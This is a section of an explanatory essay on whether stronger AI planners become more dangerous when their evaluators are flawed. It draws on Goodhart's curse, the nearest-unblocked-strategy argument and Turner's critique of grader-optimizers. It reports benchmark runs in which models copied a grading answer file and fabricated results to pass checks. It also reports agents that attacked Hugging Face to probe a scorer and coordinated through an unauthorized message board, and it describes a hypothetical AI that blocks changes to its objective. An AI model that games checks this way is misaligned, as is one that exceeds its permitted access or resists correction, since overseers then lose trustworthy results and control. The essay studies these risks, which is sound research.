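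## Whether stronger planners are more dangerous when their evaluators are flawed

Most of the searches described so far could do little damage, because the result was a wrong answer, a useless program or a lost game. Writers on AI safety worry about planners that act in the world. They argue that if such a planner has a flawed evaluator, improving its search makes it more dangerous. The argument needs five premises:

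1. The evaluator greatly overrates some plans that the search can reach.
2. A stronger search finds these plans more often.
3. They score higher than good plans.
4. Carrying them out does harm and does not merely waste effort.
5. Nothing corrects the score before the agent acts.

Suppose an evaluator mistakenly scores one plan in 1,000 above every good plan, half of these overrated plans are harmful, and a human reviewer stops 90% of the harmful ones. A planner that compares 10 plans then does harm in about 0.05% of its decisions, and one that compares 1,000 does harm in about 3.2%. If the reviewer stopped 99.9% of harmful plans, the stronger planner would do harm in about 0.03% of its decisions, less than the weaker planner did with the less reliable reviewer.

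The argument is about a stronger search with an unchanged evaluator. A more capable AI system may have both a stronger search and a better evaluator, and the argument does not show which change matters more.

### How search magnifies small errors

A number drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, but the largest of a million such numbers almost always does. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) uses an example of this kind to explain how choosing the most extreme of many options makes a very unlikely result almost certain.

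Garrabrant's second example is about small mistakes in the target. A search draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With 10 numbers, it keeps the largest about 51% of the time and the smallest otherwise. With 1,000, it keeps the largest 93% of the time, and with a million it is almost certain to. If the target is 0.501, the same percentages apply to the smallest number. The difference of 0.002 hardly affects a weak search but reverses the result of a strong one. He concludes that under strong optimization, developers need great precision just to get an approximately correct result.

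These examples are about extreme outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, connected extreme outcomes to bad ones with the term *Goodhart's curse*, which combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* says that a planner that maximizes a proxy tends to find the places where the proxy is too high, even if the proxy is right on average and the planner isn't trying to deceive anyone. A more powerful planner searches a larger space, so it can find smaller loopholes.

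In one of Arbital's examples, an agent chooses among five actions that each gain $10 and five that each lose $20. Its estimates are unbiased, but they have a standard deviation of $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. The agent picks a bad action about 90% of the time. With one action of each kind, it would pick the bad one about 38% of the time, and with ten of each, it would pick a bad one about 99% of the time. Considering more options makes the agent's choices worse because its estimates are less reliable for the bad actions.

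### Whether the evaluator overrates plans within reach

An evaluator of written plans must handle far more inputs than people can check. If a planner chose each of 200 words from just ten plausible options, it could write 10^200 different plans. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, says he is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. These figures are his personal judgment.

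The theorem about imperfect world models gives the premise some support, since it shows that practically every learned model ranks some worse policy above a better one. But the premise requires a large overestimate, and the misranking in the theorem may come from a tiny one.

Some evaluators leave a planner nothing to exploit. Turner accepts that an evaluator could score one exactly specified plan 1 and every other plan 0. A planner using this evaluator is safe from the optimizer's curse, but it can only return the plan its developers already had. He also expects the problem to be mild when there are few possible actions. He claims that nobody knows how to build an agent that maximizes a score over all real-world plans and picks one that people wanted but could not have specified themselves.

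Even if some plan would exploit the evaluator's errors, a planner may be unlikely to find it. Best-of-n sampling makes a plan at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so a very rare plan stays unlikely unless n is very large. This protection weakens when a search selects at every step, or when training makes the plan more common. The risk therefore depends on the planner as well as the evaluator.

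### Whether more search finds them more often

Each extra candidate is another chance to draw a badly overrated plan, which is the best support for this premise.

However, a search can also become stronger by checking more of each option's consequences, which can reveal that a plan is overrated. KataGo avoided the early-passing attack this way because its search reached the actual result of the game. But extra search helped much less against the ring attacks.

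A planner that relies on a learned world model doesn't have this advantage, because looking further ahead gives it more predictions but no actual results. A planner that draws more candidates and scores them the same way gains no new information about any of them. The premise is therefore most plausible for searches that add candidates without adding evidence. Even then, an average can hide the harm. In the robot-action study, best-of-75 with a faulty verifier did slightly better overall than no search but worse on some groups of tasks.

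### Whether they score higher than good plans

Finding an overrated plan does no harm if a good plan scores higher. Arbital describes an AI that produces smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, so that plan scores above average. But an AI that could build microscopic smiley faces might make so many that happy people's smiles would be only about 10^−30 of the possible total. A planner that could only affect people in ordinary ways might never find this higher-scoring plan.

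The best objection comes from the case in which true value and error are both normally distributed. The option with the highest proxy score is then overrated, but it is still the best choice. Arbital credits Garrabrant with this observation and concedes that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. Kwa and colleagues and Yano and colleagues later worked out some of them, and found that much depends on whether very high scores come mainly from good options or from errors.

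Models may also use exploits because they take less work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models from four developers on tasks such as cleaning data and searching computer logs. The models could run programs and read and write files. One task was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps when done as intended. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found an answer file meant only for the grading program and copied the answers in two steps.

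Each task also had a harder version, with changes such as more data, tighter limits or misleading files, but the same opportunities for exploits. A typical honest solution to the harder version took 23 steps instead of 12. The share of runs with an exploit increased for all 13 models, from an average of 4.6% to 9.2%. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the smaller increases could be due to chance.

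This fits the idea that exploits become more attractive as honest work gets harder. But it is indirect evidence about scores, because the models were not comparing the scores of finished plans. Thaman also measured how often the models used exploits, not how often a longer search would have selected one.

### Whether the result is harm or wasted effort

The records that o3 copied were correct, so whoever asked for them would have had the right answer, though the same method would fail on a log without an answer file. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and test a model. It saw that a checking program looked only for the right files and numbers, so it invented plausible results and submitted an empty model file. The submission is worthless, but it does harm only if somebody relies on it.

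Many overrated plans may be of this second kind. A comment on TurnTrout's earlier essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* describes the plan that wins such a search as arbitrary and of low expected value. Similarly, in the case of independent, heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues analyzed, the search is wasted but its result is no worse than a random pick. The lookup table passed off as a compiler in SpecBench mainly wasted its developers' time.

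One reason to expect stronger planners to be more dangerous is that the evaluator may overlook a harm, as when a robot's verifier scores progress but wrongly predicts that the arm will miss a person's hand. Unlike an arbitrary plan, a plan that ignores such a harm can systematically score higher than plans that take care to avoid it. Another reason is that fooling the evaluator may require doing something harmful. In Turner's example, a plan manipulates a simulated human judge into rating it highly. Such a plan might also manipulate a real judge.

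There is now a real case of harm to an outside party. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how the scorer in a test of their hacking skills worked. The case does not isolate the effect of search, because many of the agents had impossible tasks and they helped each other through an unauthorized message board. A weaker search might have led to the same attack.

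METR has since asked for the access needed to investigate what causes such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this includes access to run the same models in similar situations and see whether they repeat the behavior. Experiments that remove parts of the training data could then show how those parts influence the behavior.

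How much harm a plan can do depends on what the agent is allowed to change, as well as on how strong its search is. A program that searches for proofs can waste a mathematician's time, while a controller for a chemical reactor can cause an accident with a much weaker search.

### Whether anything corrects the score in time

Developers can respond to bad behavior by changing the objective. In a debate quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that only a rather incompetent designer would fail to provide a way to do this.

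Yudkowsky's idea of the *nearest unblocked strategy* explains why such changes may not be enough. If developers penalize a planner's top-rated plan, it may next choose the most similar plan that avoids the penalty. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imaginary AI that tries to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. When the programmers penalize this, it considers cocaine, then a new drug not on any list, then paying people to administer heroin, and then advertising it.

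After another penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later it becomes capable enough to prevent further changes to its objective, and it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

Patches can seem to work when the search is weak. Suppose a million of a planner's billion possible plans are harmful and outscore every good plan, and each patch removes 90% of the remaining harmful plans. A search that tries 1,000 random plans finds a harmful one 63% of the time before any patches, about 10% of the time after one patch and about 1% after two. The developers might reasonably stop there, but 10,000 harmful plans remain, and a search that tries a million random plans will almost certainly find one.

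Arbital lists three conditions for the problem. The planner must choose plans by their results, so that a similar plan can serve the same purpose. There must be too many similar plans for the developers to list them all. And the planner must lack an exact definition of success. A chess program doesn't meet the last condition because it has an exact definition of checkmate, so its developers don't need to keep adding rules about which positions count as winning.

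*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* looks at whether a more general patch can be learned from specific ones. Yudkowsky doubts that labeled examples would be enough, because the things people care about are too varied for the examples to cover. He prefers to let the AI use only approved kinds of strategy, which avoids the need to list everything it must not do.

A commenter named Paul objects that sensible developers would never build a system that maximizes a simple goal with penalties added for each bad solution, because it obviously wouldn't work. He expects most of them to explore designs that either work or fail for subtler reasons. Yudkowsky suspects that the alternatives, such as agents that choose actions people would approve of, will also maximize something over a very large range of options. They disagree mostly about which systems people will build.

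The best experimental evidence for correction comes from Thaman's benchmark. In the original setup, grading scripts and other useful files were in places the models could read, as in some widely used public benchmarks. Thaman then limited which files the models could read, protected the files used for grading, made the format checks stricter, randomized intermediate results and verified individual steps. Across all models and tasks, the changes had these effects:

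| Setup | Runs with an exploit | Tasks completed correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Hardened | 0.8% | 82.8% |

Exploits fell by 88%, and the small drop in success could easily be due to chance. The size of the reduction is somewhat uncertain because the exploit rates listed for the individual models average 4.6%, not 6.5%. The automated rules for flagging exploits can also miss new kinds, though a manual check of 50 unflagged runs found none.

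Blocking exploits lowered the exploit rate, and most runs then had no detected exploit. o3 solved the log task honestly once it could no longer access the file of answers. Blocking one exploit therefore did not always lead to another, and a determined effort to block them can work well, at least for these models and tasks. However, Thaman did not vary the strength of the search, and expects hardening to become less effective as models improve unless evaluations improve too.

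The danger also depends on whether errors can be caught before a plan is carried out. A developer can discard a faulty program after testing it, but can't undo a robot's collision. A final human review helps only if it comes before the action and the planner can't keep submitting plans until one is approved.

### Agents that don't maximize an evaluation

Turner accepts much of the argument but rejects the assumption that an intelligent agent must choose plans by maximizing an evaluation of them. He calls an agent that aims to maximize such an evaluation a *grader-optimizer*. If the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, the agent aims for high estimates rather than diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader.

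His main example compares two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. The first child benefits from finding behavior that his mother would mistake for hard work, but the second doesn't. On his first day at school, the second child notices that talking with his friends about a video game will distract him in class, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He plans and may compare a few options without aiming for a high rating.

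Turner is concerned about agents whose own goal is a high evaluation. He considers that design wasteful as well as dangerous, because the developers have to keep strengthening the evaluator against a planner they built to find its weaknesses. He does not object to using rewards in training, which change how an agent thinks but may not make it want the reward.

In a follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner argues that an agent's values guide its search for plans and are not a score that the search tries to maximize. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking would avoid plans likely to fool it, because being fooled would keep it from achieving what it values. For example, an agent that wants to learn would avoid a plan that only makes it feel as though it has learned.

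One strong reply is that the optimizer's curse doesn't depend on motives. The company that picked the project with the highest estimate wanted a valuable project, not a high estimate, and it was still disappointed. The second child would also tend to pick a plan he overrated if he compared 1,000 ways of studying. He could consider fewer plans, but that would be a weaker search. He could also discount his estimates, but as Arbital notes, a wide search will exploit any large error in the discount.

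Another reply is that giving an agent the right values may be as hard as building a reliable evaluator. Suppose developers reward an AI for making diamonds but sometimes mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones. The AI may come to value the pictures, and it will then use all its planning ability to get them. The developers don't get what they wanted, even though the AI isn't trying to fool anyone.

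Even an AI that values diamonds could run into a similar problem. If it looks for more efficient ways to make them, it may consider processes that leave more impurities, and at some point it has to decide whether the product still counts as a diamond. A search for efficiency can therefore lead an AI to the weak points of a concept even when it isn't looking for them.

Defenders of evaluators add that an imperfect evaluator is good enough if it withstands the plans that a particular agent can find, and that it can examine the agent's reasoning as well as the finished plan. Turner's confidence figures show that he thinks this is unlikely to work against a very capable planner.

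Turner's objection narrows where the argument applies but does not refute it. Best-of-n, beam search and the cross-entropy method are designed to choose by score, so the argument can apply to them whether or not any part of the system has a high score as a goal. The argument may not apply to a trained agent that considers a few plans and acts on what it has learned to value. It might also apply less to a quantilizer, which is designed not to simply choose the highest-scoring plan.

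### When the evaluator improves too

A developer who improves the planner may also improve the evaluator. If a fraction p of plans are badly overrated and a search tries n plans, the chance of finding at least one depends mainly on the product of n and p. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is overrated and the search tries 1,000 plans, so the chance is 63%. If the next system searches ten times as many plans, its chance depends on the new evaluator:

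| Overrated plans | Plans searched | Chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | About 10% |

The more capable system is safer only if the share of overrated plans falls by a larger factor than the number of plans rises. The evaluator may have to improve much more when a search chooses at every step, because doubling the number of options at each of ten steps makes the largest possible increase in a plan's probability 1,024 times as large.

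Yudkowsky argues that however much an AI learned, it would not correct a mistake in the definition of human values it was given. Suppose developers define human values as something the AI can discover by studying human brains. At first it is unsure what the definition implies, so it treats people's objections as useful evidence. Later it learns everything about the brain and correctly concludes that giving people heroin is best under that definition. It then has no reason to treat their objections as new information.

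This is a good reply to the hope that learning alone will correct the evaluator. It is weaker when developers keep revising the definition, if the system allows them to and they notice the problem in time. People also keep each other in check reasonably well without a complete theory of human motives, and evaluators that improve along with planners might keep them in check in a similar way.

The available evidence is mixed. In SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, but Ishibashi and colleagues found more exploits among more capable models. KataGo's developers trained later versions against ring attacks, but new adversaries still beat them. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of stronger search because they also change the model's training, its ability or its opponents.

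Thaman's results show how much training matters. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of the tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but on the standard tasks o3 used exploits in 11.8% of runs, while none were detected in Claude's. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model but had exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. V3 was trained mainly on examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, though their training differed in other ways too. All four models faced the same evaluator, and their ability to complete the tasks was a poor guide to how often they exploited it.
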